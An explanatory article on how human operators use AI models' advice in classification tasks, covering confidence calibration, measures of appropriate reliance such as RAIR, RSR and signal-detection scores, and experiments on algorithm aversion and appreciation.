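# How AI models advise people on hard classification tasks

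## What it means for a model to advise a person

Many jobs involve classifying cases. A radiologist decides whether a spot on a scan is a tumour, a fact-checker decides whether a claim is true, and a news editor decides whether a video is real. AI models can make the same judgments, and one common way to use them is as advisers. The professional sees the model's output before deciding, but doesn't have to follow it. Researchers study when people follow this advice, when they should, and whether some forms of advice make it easier for them to notice that the model is wrong.

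"Operator" means the person who classifies the case and has the final say, whether that person is a surgeon or a volunteer checking claims online. A hard case is one that operators working alone often get wrong. Advice can help most on hard cases, but a model's confidence also tends to be least reliable on them.

### Classifiers, confidence and calibration

In a classification task, each case belongs under one answer from a short, fixed list. A classifier is a program that takes in a case and outputs one of those answers. Developers train it on many cases whose right answers they already know, adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs match those answers, and then test it on cases they held back. A large language model can often do the same work from a written instruction.

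Most classifiers produce a confidence score with each answer, a number between 0 and 1 that represents the probability that the answer is right. With a language model, developers can compute the score from the probabilities it assigns to its words, or prompt it for a percentage. The score is useful to an operator only if it is calibrated. *CALIBER* (2026) gives the standard definition of calibration: among answers with confidence *p*, a share *p* are correct. For example, about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence should be right.

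Operators need confidence levels that distinguish likely mistakes from likely correct answers even more than they need calibration, and the two are easy to confuse. Suppose three models each classify 100 cases and get 80 right. The first gives every answer 80% confidence. The second gives 96% to 50 answers, of which 48 are right, and 64% to the other 50, of which 32 are right. The third gives every answer 99%. The first two are perfectly calibrated and the third is badly overconfident. Only the second model's confidence levels help an operator find mistakes, since 18 of its 20 errors are among the answers it gave 64%.

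*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues for calibration with a similar pair of models. Both are right 90% of the time, but only one has confidence that tracks its correctness and so flags its own errors. But flagging errors takes more than calibration, as the model with the flat 80% shows. *CALIBER* separates the two properties into "absolute calibration" and "failure prediction". Failure prediction is whether right answers tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones.

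A common measure that responds to both is the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and result:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − cᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the confidence on case i, and cᵢ is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. A lower score is better. The three models above score 0.160, 0.134 and 0.196.

How well do real models do? ffrench-Constant and Huang (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, prompted 15 leading language models for their confidence and scored the replies. The best two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, reached 0.103. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, far worse than the 0.1875 that anyone could earn by guessing among four options and claiming 25% each time. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated. (A low Brier score also takes a good number of right answers, so the ranking isn't purely one of calibration.)

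Models are usually overconfident. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study (the researchers fixed their plan before collecting data), found that models' confidence exceeded their accuracy on average. The gap was larger on hard tasks, and the models were underconfident on the easiest ones. The problem is older than language models. According to *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Model-Based Entity Matching* (2025), simple neural networks of the early 2000s were typically well calibrated, but tests in 2017 found that the leading networks of that time were not. One reason it gives is that training pushes a network to put high confidence on the correct class but does not reward it for stating that confidence accurately.

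All these figures assume that somebody knows the right answer. Sometimes a later event settles it, as when a biopsy comes back or a parolee reoffends. Sometimes the testers know because they made the fake video themselves. Often, though, the "right answer" is the opinion of other experts, which the predictions being tested can influence. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes a 1941 study in which psychiatric staff predicted how 343 patients would respond to electroshock therapy. The patients' actual responses were later judged at a staff meeting. Grove and Meehl infer that the predictions probably influenced those judgments in the staff's favour. Even so, a 30-item rating scale placed about 81% of the patients correctly, compared with about 45% for the staff. A model's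 measured accuracy can be inflated in the same way if the experts who set the reference answers have seen its output.

### Advice and its neighbours

Psychologists define advice broadly. Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions*, define it as any opinion or information that an advisor shares with a decision maker about a specific decision problem. Applied to models, this definition covers any output about a case that the operator sees before the final decision, such as a suggested answer, a warning flag or a highlighted patch of a scan.

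When a model advises a person, the person sees the model's answer and then makes up their own mind. Other ways of using a model differ in who decides. Suppose the model classes a video as fake and the operator, working alone, would call it real. Under automation, the model's answer takes effect and the video comes down. Under deferral, the model decides some cases and passes the rest to a person, so the outcome depends on whether it passes this one on. Under aggregation, the operator and the model each judge the video without seeing the other's answer, and a rule fixed in advance combines the two. The rule has to weigh the answers, perhaps by confidence or past accuracy, because a plain vote would tie whenever they disagree.

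These are differences in who holds authority, and the operator's behaviour can erase them. An operator who accepts every output has in effect automated the decision, even if they still sign off on it, while one who ignores every output is deciding without the model's help.

### The judge and the advisor

Psychologists had a laboratory version of this arrangement well before there were AI models worth consulting. *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (Sniezek and Buckley, 1995) introduced the judge-advisor system, in which a judge makes the decision and is responsible for it, and one or more advisors provide input. According to *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems* (Treffenstädt, 2017), existing research did not cover this arrangement, because studies of group decisions mostly looked at equal partners and studies of individual decisions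 left other people out.

In a typical experiment, the judge forms an opinion on a problem, receives advice, and then keeps or revises the opinion. Treffenstädt notes that in many of these studies the "advisor" was a series of computer-generated numbers, or opinions recorded from earlier participants, so putting a model in the advisor's place was a small change. Researchers have suggested that judges give a human advisor's view some token weight because an advisor they ignored might stop helping, but an operator has no such reason to give weight to a model's advice.

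Experimenters run the arrangement in two orders. In the answer-first order, the operator commits to an answer, then sees the advice and may change it. In the other, the operator sees the advice from the start. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of how people rely on AI advice. Twenty used the answer-first order and 4 gave advice from the start, with some using both. Experimenters prefer the answer-first order because only it records what the operator thought beforehand. Without that record, nobody can tell whether the operator followed the advice or already agreed with it.

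But committing to an answer first may change how the operator treats the advice. Yaniv et al. (2012) discuss one explanation for why people favour their own opinions, which is that they have access to the reasons behind their own view but not behind anyone else's. An operator who has just worked through a case has those reasons fresh in mind, while one who sees the advice first may never form them. So results from experiments in which people answer before seeing advice may not apply to a workplace where the model's output is already on the screen when the operator opens the file.

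### Meehl's question

The question of what a person should do with a formula's output goes back to the psychologist Paul Meehl, who asked in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) whether a statistical rule or a trained clinician predicts better from the same facts about a person. By Grove and Meehl's count there were then about 20 comparisons, and the rule did as well or better in every one. Their later tally covered 136 studies: 64 favoured the rule, 64 were roughly even and 8 favoured the clinician. In *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, Recht (2025) accepts the finding but thinks the terms of the comparison nearly guarantee it. Meehl considered only questions with a few possible outcomes and data that a machine can read, and scored both sides on their average over many cases. If the future resembles the past, a rule fitted to past averages is very hard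 to beat on those terms. Classification with a trained model meets all of these conditions. But these comparisons set the person against the rule, so they didn't test a person who reads the rule's output and then decides. Many clinicians replied that they used both methods anyway. Grove and Meehl treated this as an evasion, since someone still has to decide how the facts about a particular patient add up to a prediction.

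### Why a person keeps the final say

One reason not to let a more accurate model decide is that the operator may know something the model does not. Meehl's example, which Recht retells, is a Professor Glotz who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has a broken leg this Friday. Anyone who knows about the leg should overrule the statistics. The argument is sound, but such exceptions seem to be rarer than the people looking for them believe. In a majority of the 136 studies, the clinicians had all the information that went into the rule and more, and they seldom did better as a result.

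Accountability is a separate reason to keep a person involved, and it would hold even if operators never improved on the model. Someone has to explain the diagnosis to the patient and answer for it if it was wrong. Recht also warns of gradual harms when algorithms support decisions, including the erosion of expertise and the loss of room for discretion. The erosion of expertise is in some tension with accountability, because a person can hardly take responsibility for a judgment they no longer have the skill to make.

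Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement and medical devices. Providers must supply these systems in a form that lets overseers understand their limits, interpret their output correctly, and disregard, override or reverse it in any particular situation. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as the "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output". For remote biometric identification, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions, for instance in law enforcement.

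These duties do not yet apply. The law firm Cooley reports that an amending regulation of July 2026 delayed their start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the clause on automation bias, which requires providers to enable awareness of the bias, does not adequately address how design and context contribute to it. The right to override a system also helps only operators who can tell when to override it.

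### One hundred cases

A small worked example shows what is at stake in that last point, and later sections will return to it. Take 100 cases with two possible answers each. The operator alone gets 70 right and the model alone gets 80. Assume their errors are independent, so that the model is right on 80% of the cases the operator gets right and also on 80% of those the operator gets wrong. Multiplying out (0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, and so on) gives four groups:

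| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator right | 56 | 14 | 70 |
| Operator wrong | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Suppose the model tells the operator its answer. In 56 cases both are right, and the advice repeats what the operator already thinks. In 6 cases both are wrong, and since there are only two possible answers, they give the same wrong one, so the advice confirms the mistake. This may make the operator more confident in the mistake, which is bad in itself, but it doesn't change the answer. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance only over cases where the person and the model disagree, because when they agree, there is no way to tell whether the person followed the model or their own judgment.

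That leaves 38 cases. In 24 of them only the model is right, so accepting the advice gains a case, and rejecting it is under-reliance. In the other 14 only the operator is right, so accepting the advice loses a case that the operator would have got right alone, which is over-reliance. If the operator accepts a share *a* of the advice in the 24 and a share *b* in the 14, then

cases right = 70 + 24a − 14b

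An operator who never accepts the model's advice stays at 70, and one who always accepts it gets the model's 80. Accepting all 24 pieces of good advice and none of the 14 bad ones would give 94, and the reverse would give 56. An operator who can't tell good advice from bad, and accepts the same share *r* of both, gets 70 + 10r, which is never more than 80. To beat the model, the operator has to accept good advice at a higher rate than bad.

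Assuming that the errors are independent probably overstates how much advice can help, because a blurred scan is likely to be hard for both the operator and the model. If all 20 of the model's errors fell on cases that the operator also gets wrong, the 14 cases that only the operator gets right would fall to 0, and the 24 that only the model gets right would fall to 10. The pair could then get at most 80 cases right, however well the operator judged the advice. If the errors never coincided, the two groups would be 20 and 30, and an operator who always knew when to follow the model could get all 100 right. The operator's accuracy is 70% and the model's is 80% in both scenarios, so accuracy alone doesn't determine how much advice can help.

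The example also assumes that agreement never changes an answer. This seems about right for a model that names its answer, but a hint might work differently. An operator who sees a suspicious patch of the scan without a verdict could look again at one of the 6 and get it right.

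## How reliance on advice is measured

In the example of 100 cases, the result depended on how often the operator accepts the model's advice when it is right and how often they accept it when it is wrong. Researchers estimate these two rates from experiments. Whether people trust the model and how often they agree with it are easier to measure, but neither is a good substitute.

### Trust and reliance

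*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, and reliance as acting on that party's advice. Researchers measure trust with questionnaires because it is an attitude, but they can observe reliance directly because it is behaviour. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a client who doesn't trust a bank adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best option. People also sometimes reject a particular piece of advice from an adviser they generally trust.

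Self-reported reliance and trust are only loosely related to behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of how far they relied on an AI system correlated with how often they followed its advice at r = 0.425, which means the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Behaviour can also change while trust stays about the same. Schemmer and colleagues asked people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, and showed some of them which words had influenced the model. Those participants corrected 39% of their own mistakes when the model's advice was right, compared with 30% for participants who weren't shown the words. Average trust was 4.40 in one group and 4.45 in the other, on a 7-point scale.

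### Agreement, switching and weight of advice

The simplest behavioural measure is the agreement fraction, the share of final answers that match the model's. It overstates reliance because people often reach the model's answer without using its advice. In the 100 cases, an operator who never looks at the advice still gives the model's answer 62 times.

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) therefore also reports the switch fraction, which is how often people adopt the advice after first disagreeing with it. The operator who never looks has a switch fraction of 0 out of 38.

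Some tasks ask for a number instead of a class, such as the probability that a spot is a tumour. The usual measure is then the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a radiologist first estimates a 30% chance of a tumour, the model estimates 80%, and the radiologist settles on 45%. The weight of advice is 15/50, or 0.3, meaning the radiologist moved 30% of the way towards the model's estimate. If anything above 50% counts as a tumour, the radiologist's classification hasn't changed, so the switch fraction would show no reliance. Weight of advice captures smaller movements, but it is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice.

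In *Receiving Other People's Advice*, Yaniv (2004) found that people tend to give their own opinion more weight than the adviser's. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality.

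These measures describe how much people rely on advice, but not whether they should. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) calls judging this a more complex challenge, because it requires checking both that people follow advice when it helps and that they don't follow it when it doesn't.

A common approach is to measure reliance only by whether the advice and the final answer were right. If both were wrong, the case counts as over-reliance. Raees and Papangelis found this approach in 10 of the 22 studies they examined. It has the same flaw as the agreement fraction. The operator who never looks at the advice still gets 6 of the 20 cases with wrong advice wrong, so 30% of those cases would count as over-reliance.

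### Four outcomes and two ratios

Schemmer and colleagues avoid this by using the answer-first order. The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. They drop the four in which the first answer and the advice agree, and name the other four:

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance |
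| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |

Two ratios summarise the outcomes. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of the operator's own errors that they correct after right advice. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of their own right answers that they keep against wrong advice:

RAIR = correct AI reliance / (correct AI reliance + under-reliance)

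RSR = correct self-reliance / (correct self-reliance + over-reliance)

In the 100 cases, the denominators are 24 and 14. An operator who always knew whom to believe would score 1 on both.

In one of the dropped combinations, the operator and the model are both wrong at first but the operator ends up right. Schemmer and colleagues regard this as collaboration, not reliance. If hints help in this way, the two ratios alone would not show the benefit.

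The ratios measure reliance by degree, but people also talk about "appropriate reliance" as something an operator either achieves or doesn't. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate if the advised person is more accurate than both the person alone and the model alone, a threshold known as complementarity. Whether anyone can reach it depends on the kind of errors the model makes. A person may learn to spot errors that follow a pattern, but nobody can spot random ones, so the best policy then is to always go with whichever of the two, person or model, is more accurate on average.

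Participants who judged hotel reviews without highlighted words had a RAIR of 30% and an RSR of 72%. This means they accepted 30% of the right advice and 28% of the wrong advice, rejecting most of both. Schemmer and colleagues took the RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but a high RSR means little unless RAIR is high too, because people can get a high RSR by rejecting most advice.

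### Discrimination and response bias

Signal detection theory offers a way to interpret the two ratios together. Psychologists use it to separate how well people detect something faint, such as a quiet tone in noise, from how readily they say they detected it. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applied it to people who check AI output, and *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) used it to analyse advice.

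The hit rate (HR) is the share of right advice that the operator accepts, and the false-alarm rate (FAR) is the share of wrong advice that the operator accepts. Both cover only cases where the operator's first answer conflicts with the advice. With two classes, HR equals RAIR, and FAR equals 1 − RSR.

The theory supposes that each piece of advice gives the operator some impression of how good it is. Right advice looks better on average, but the impressions overlap. They form two bell curves of equal width, one for right advice and one for wrong, and the operator accepts anything that looks better than a certain threshold. Discrimination, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves. Response bias, written c, is how far the threshold lies from the midpoint between them. Both come from the two rates:

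d′ = z(HR) − z(FAR)

c = −(z(HR) + z(FAR)) / 2

The function z turns a share into a position on a standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the centre. For example, z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A d′ of 0 means the operator can't tell right advice from wrong. The operator tends to reject advice when c is positive and to accept it when c is negative.

Berger and colleagues found that, on average across ten datasets, people accepted 34% of the right advice and 20% of the wrong advice that conflicted with their own answer. Since z(0.34) is −0.41 and z(0.20) is −0.84, d′ is 0.43 and c is 0.63, which means people were slightly able to tell right advice from wrong and mostly kept their own answers. For participants who judged hotel reviews without highlighted words, the group averages give a d′ of only 0.04 and a c of 0.56, so almost all of their apparent resistance to wrong advice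 was response bias.

A combined score for appropriate reliance can rise just because people accept more advice, both right and wrong, as long as most of the advice is right. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that adding explanations to the advice raised such a score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations' effect on how often people followed the advice did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice, and the paper cautions against concluding that explanations helped people tell the two apart.

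### From acceptance rates to accuracy

Berger and colleagues also give an equation for how accurate an advised operator will be. It makes the same assumptions as the example of 100 cases: two classes, independent errors, and no change of answer when the model agrees. If pH is the operator's accuracy alone and pAI is the model's, there are three ways to end up right:

- Both are right, with probability pH·pAI.
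- Only the operator is right, and rejects the advice: pH(1 − pAI)(1 − FAR).
- Only the model is right, and the operator accepts the advice: (1 − pH)pAI·HR.

Adding these gives

accuracy = pH·pAI + pH(1 − pAI)(1 − FAR) + (1 − pH)pAI·HR

This generalizes the earlier formula, 70 + 24a − 14b, to any accuracies, with HR replacing *a* and FAR replacing *b*. With pH = 0.70, pAI = 0.80, HR = 0.34 and FAR = 0.20, the three terms are 0.560, 0.112 and 0.082, which add up to about 75%. The operator therefore scores higher with the advice than alone (70%), but lower than the model alone (80%).

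The table shows what other operators would score with the same pH and pAI.

| Operator | HR | FAR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects all advice | 0 | 0 | 70% |
| Average rates from Berger and colleagues | 0.34 | 0.20 | 75.4% |
| Same d′, no response bias | 0.58 | 0.42 | 78.2% |
| Accepts all advice | 1 | 1 | 80% |
| Same d′, best possible response bias | 0.93 | 0.85 | 80.4% |
| Perfect discrimination | 1 | 0 | 94% |

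If an operator's ability to tell good advice from bad (d′) stays at 0.43, the operator can reach at most 80.4%, by accepting nearly all the advice. That is hardly better than accepting all of it. Encouraging this operator to rely on the model more would gain about 5 points, and the remaining 14 or so would have to come from getting better at telling good advice from bad.

The equation also helps in interpreting experiments that include more wrong advice than the model would normally give. Schemmer and colleagues' model was 86% accurate, but they chose the reviews so that its advice was right only half the time. Participants without highlighted words scored 55.5% before advice and 53.9% after it, so the advice seemed to do slight harm. The equation predicts 54.3% for this group, which is close. If the same people had accepted advice at the same rates from the model at its normal 86%, they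 would have scored about 65%. Their behaviour is identical in the two calculations, and only the share of wrong advice differs. (People might of course accept more advice from a model that was right more often.)

Where errors are not independent, researchers can replace the products in the equation with the observed shares of cases. Acceptance rates are harder to estimate when people do not give an answer before seeing the advice. For experiments in which one group worked alone and another saw the advice, Berger and colleagues estimated the rates by comparing the groups. If 40% of the unaided group disagreed with the model on a case and only 30% of the advised group did, the advice reduced disagreement by 10 of a possible 40 percentage points, so the acceptance rate was 25%. This method measures only net movement, because switches towards the model and switches away from it cancel out.

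### Separating the two kinds of loss

All of these measures judge advice by how it turned out. Suppose a piece of advice has a 90% chance of being right, the operator's own answer has a 50% chance, and the operator accepts the advice. If the advice turns out to be wrong, the case may count as over-reliance, although accepting was the sensible choice. Guo and colleagues instead compare the operator with an ideally rational decision-maker who sees the case, the operator's answer and the model's answer, works out the odds correctly, and chooses one of the two answers. They calculate four scores:

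- The baseline is the score of the operator alone or the model alone, whichever is higher.
- The benchmark is the rational decision-maker's score.
- The constrained benchmark is what the rational decision-maker would score if they had to accept advice as often as the operator does, but could choose which advice to accept.
- The behavioural score is what the operator actually scores with advice.

The reliance loss is the gap between the benchmark and the constrained benchmark, and comes from accepting too much or too little advice overall. The discrimination loss is the gap between the constrained benchmark and the behavioural score, and comes from accepting the wrong pieces of advice. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the difference between the benchmark and the baseline, which is the most that combining human and AI judgements could add.

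Take the operator who scores 75.4% and suppose, generously, that a rational decision-maker could always tell who was right when the two disagreed. The baseline is 80 and the benchmark is 94. This operator accepts the advice in about 11 of the 38 conflicts. A rational decision-maker limited to 11 would pick 11 in which the model was right, and score 81. So the reliance loss is 13 points and the discrimination loss 5.6 points, or 0.93 and 0.40 after dividing by 14. (They add up to more than 1 because the operator did worse than the baseline.)

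This seems to reverse the earlier conclusion, that relying more would gain only 5 points and better discrimination about 14, because the two calculations fix the problems in a different order. Guo and colleagues' reliance loss is what a perfect judge of advice would gain by accepting more of it, while the table shows what this operator, whose judgment is poor, would gain. Accepting more advice helps much more when someone can pick the right pieces, so simply urging people to accept more wouldn't necessarily recover a large reliance loss. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that in practice, steps to reduce one loss will probably affect the other.

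Their method has changed the interpretation of some experiments. Bansal and colleagues gave people questions from a US law school admission test, along with advice from a model about as accurate as they were, and suspected that explanations had made people over-rely on it. In the reanalysis, participants did accept more advice than was ideal, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from accepting advice on the wrong questions. In an experiment on hotel reviews by Lai and Tan, even the rational decision-maker scored only slightly higher than the model alone. The model was so much better than the participants that their answers added almost nothing, which made the experiment a poor test of complementarity.

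The benchmark is hard to estimate when every case is a different piece of text, because nobody can observe how often the model is right on a case that occurs only once. Guo and colleagues calculated an upper bound by treating the outcomes in the sample as fully predictable, and checked their conclusions against a lower bound calculated by grouping similar cases.

### Rare classes

All of these measures become harder to interpret when one class is rare. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) recall a well-known example from breast cancer screening. Suppose 1% of the women screened have cancer, and the test flags 80% of cancers and clears 90% of healthy women. Out of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and the test flags 8 of them. It also flags 99 of the 990 healthy women, so only about 7% of the women it flags have cancer.

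If a model produces these flags and the operator's first answer is always "healthy", RAIR is calculated from 8 cases and RSR from 99, so one changed answer moves RAIR by more than 12 points and RSR by about 1. Accuracy is also a poor guide. An operator who rejects every flag is right 99% of the time but misses every cancer, while one who accepts every flag is right 90% of the time and catches 8. Accepting every flag is better if missing a cancer is more than about 12 times as bad as a false alarm. The two ratios and the accuracy equation don't account for how bad each kind of error is. Guo and colleagues' method does, by scoring decisions by their payoffs.

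Von Felten and colleagues tested how people use advice from a model whose training data misrepresents how common each class is. They asked 46 people in the UK to diagnose a cold, influenza or dengue from a patient's symptoms, before and after seeing a model's advice. The instructions described dengue as very rare, with only six locally acquired cases reported in Europe. Each participant used two models. One was trained on equal numbers of cases of each disease. The other was trained on about 90% dengue cases, so it diagnosed dengue far too often. The models were 82% and 73% accurate on the same test cases, but the researchers showed 30 right and 30 wrong predictions from each so that only the kind of error would differ.

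With the unbalanced model, average RAIR fell from 0.55 to 0.12 and RSR rose from 0.58 to 0.75. Von Felten and colleagues suggest that some participants noticed the pattern in the errors and stopped relying on the model altogether, even when it was right. Participants accepted only 12% of the right advice and gave up 25% of their own right answers when the advice was wrong, although RSR alone suggests that they became better at resisting wrong advice. Taken at face value, d′ fell from 0.33 to −0.50, which would mean that they were worse than chance at telling good advice from bad. The true figure may be less extreme, because with three diseases a person can abandon a right answer without adopting the model's. d′ can't be calculated for participants who never accepted any advice, because z(0) is infinite.

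The answer key also did not reflect how rare dengue is in Europe. The researchers generated 100,000 artificial patients for each disease, so dengue was about as common as a cold among the patients they started from. Participants who believed the instructions had good reason to doubt almost any diagnosis of dengue, but the study counted this as under-reliance whenever dengue was both the model's answer and the one in the key. Some of the fall in RAIR may reflect people using what they had been told about how rare the disease was.

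As participants worked through cases with the unbalanced model, they also chose dengue more often in their first answers, before seeing its advice. The measures treat the first answer as what the operator would have said without the model, which was no longer true here. When an operator has picked up a model's mistakes, their first answer will already match its advice, and the ratios leave those cases out.

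## When people accept or reject a model's advice

Psychologists have found both that people avoid algorithms (algorithm aversion) and that people prefer them (algorithm appreciation). In this research, "algorithm" means any formula or rule that turns data into an answer, including a trained model. The two findings conflict less than their names suggest, because the experiments gave people different choices. Both findings concern how much advice people accept. When something changes how much they accept, it also matters whether the change improves discrimination or only shifts response bias.

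### Algorithm aversion

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments in which people chose between a statistical model's forecasts and a person's. In the first, 361 people played business school admissions officers. They used facts such as test scores and work experience to forecast how well real past applicants had done compared with their classmates. A model built from the same kind of data also forecast how well these applicants had done.

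The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and learned how accurate each one was. Another watched the model make 15 forecasts and learned how accurate each of those was. A third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid based on their own forecasts or the model's for the next 10 applicants, earning $1 for every forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth.

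People who had seen the model at work chose it less often than people who had not, even if they had seen it outperform them. The model was more accurate than the participants in all five experiments, so avoiding it tended to cost them money. Dietvorst and colleagues argue that people avoid the model because they lose confidence in it faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. For example, a driver who picks a slow route thinks little of it, but may stop using a satnav that does the same. People's attachment to their own forecasts can't fully explain the result, because it also held when they chose between the model's forecasts and another participant's.

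The choice covered all 10 forecasts, so nobody could accept the model's good forecasts and reject its bad ones. The experiments therefore show a change in response bias but did not test discrimination.

### Algorithm appreciation

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, gave people the same advice but varied whether they attributed it to other people or to an algorithm. In the first of their six experiments, 202 people guessed someone's weight from a photograph, saw advice, and guessed again. The advice was always 163 pounds, one pound below the true weight. It was the average of 415 earlier guesses, so the researchers could truthfully attribute it to either source.

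The average weight of advice was 0.45 when the label named an algorithm and 0.30 when it named other people. At those rates, someone whose first guess was 143 pounds would move to 152 with the first label and 149 with the second. People showed the same preference when they forecast the chart positions of songs and when they predicted how attractive one stranger would find another. Other researchers in the field expected the opposite when asked to predict the result of the attraction experiment.

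In the photograph task the advice was almost perfect, so people who moved their answers further towards it nearly always did better. Because the task included no bad advice, it can't show whether the algorithm label made people better at judging advice or just more willing to accept it.

### Why both can be true

Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. Logg and colleagues point out that in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, too, people who hadn't watched the model perform chose it more often than they chose the human. So the aversion in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments was a reaction to errors, and many later papers are wrong to cite those experiments as evidence of a general dislike of algorithms. But seeing errors doesn't always cause aversion. In a 1999 study that Logg and colleagues also cite, people still preferred a computer's advice after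 it had erred.

The two sets of experiments also differ in what they compared the algorithm with. People tend to overrate their own judgement and discount advice from anyone, so someone who prefers their own forecast to a model's might also have rejected a colleague's. When Logg and colleagues had people choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, appreciation of the algorithm weakened. That comparison is more relevant to an operator who already has an opinion about the case. Even with a weight of 0.45, people stayed closer to their first guess than to the advice.

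The type of task may also matter, although the evidence is mixed. People rely more on friends than on algorithms for recommendations of books, films and jokes, and a 2019 study by Castelo and colleagues found more aversion to algorithms in subjective tasks than in objective ones. But when Logg and colleagues tested the most subjective task they could think of, predicting attraction, people still gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from other people.

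Finally, people may object to handing over the decision more than to the algorithm itself. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. An operator with the final say can always do that. However, more control may only make people accept more advice, whether good or bad. A 2024 study by Tse and colleagues found that giving people more freedom in the final decision can lead them to over-rely on an algorithm even when it performs badly.

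Sources differ on whether people more often favor or resist algorithmic advice. *In Praise of Computation* reports that people divide about equally when they simply choose between a human and an algorithm, and that many don't change their minds after learning more about the algorithm. Epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), a synopsis of an article in the medical journal JAMA, says that 75% of studies on algorithmic advice find aversion to it. That percentage doesn't show how strong the aversion is, and it depends on what the studies compared. In the photograph task, the algorithm label made about as much difference as describing an adviser as high quality instead of low quality did in the pooled analysis of 129 datasets mentioned earlier. People may treat the label as a clue to quality.

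### Deciding to respond, then deciding how far to move

Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, tested this with over 1,100 crowdworkers (people paid to do small online tasks). The four main tasks each had 32 cases with two possible answers. Participants judged which period a painting came from, which US city a photo showed, whether an online comment was sarcastic, or whether a person described by census data earned at least $50,000. They answered on a slider that ran from certainty in one answer to certainty in the other, saw advice on the same scale, and could then move the slider.

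The advice came from the average answers of about 50 earlier participants, with some random shifts. Half the participants saw it with an AI label and half with a human label, and the researchers told both groups that the source was 80% accurate. Nobody learned during the task whether an answer or a piece of advice was right.

Vodrahalli and colleagues describe how people respond to advice in two steps. In the first, activation, a person decides whether to respond at all. They counted any movement of at least 3.5% of the slider's length as a response. In the second, integration, the person decides how far to move the slider.

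| Task | Expected to do better | Responded to "human" advice | Responded to "AI" advice | Accuracy gain, "human" | Accuracy gain, "AI" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | AI (67%) | 46.0% | 52.3% | 7.1 points | 11.8 points |
| Cities | AI (62%) | 48.2% | 54.5% | 3.7 points | 6.2 points |
| Income | AI (66%) | 41.8% | 47.5% | 2.4 points | 3.5 points |
| Sarcasm | Humans (80%) | 39.8% | 34.0% | 3.3 points | 3.3 points |

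The second column shows which adviser most participants expected to be better at the task. In all four tasks, people responded more often to the adviser that most of them favoured. Among those who changed their answer to the other class, how far they moved did not differ significantly between the adviser labels. The label therefore seems to affect whether people respond to advice, but not how far they move when they switch classes.

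An average weight of advice does not show this distinction. It is roughly the share of people who respond multiplied by how far they move, so an average of 0.3 could mean that everyone moves 30% of the way or that 30% of people move all the way. When the advice favours the other class, people who each move 30% of the way may all keep their classification, like the radiologist in the earlier example, but if 30% of people move all the way, 30% of the classifications change.

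Most of the accuracy gains in the table fit a shift in response bias. The advice was usually right, so responding to it more often usually helped. In the sarcasm task, where more of the advice was wrong, people responded more to the human label but gained no more from it. The painting task fits less well, since the AI label raised the accuracy gain by two-thirds but the response rate by only about a seventh. Each group had only about 70 people, so this may be due to chance.

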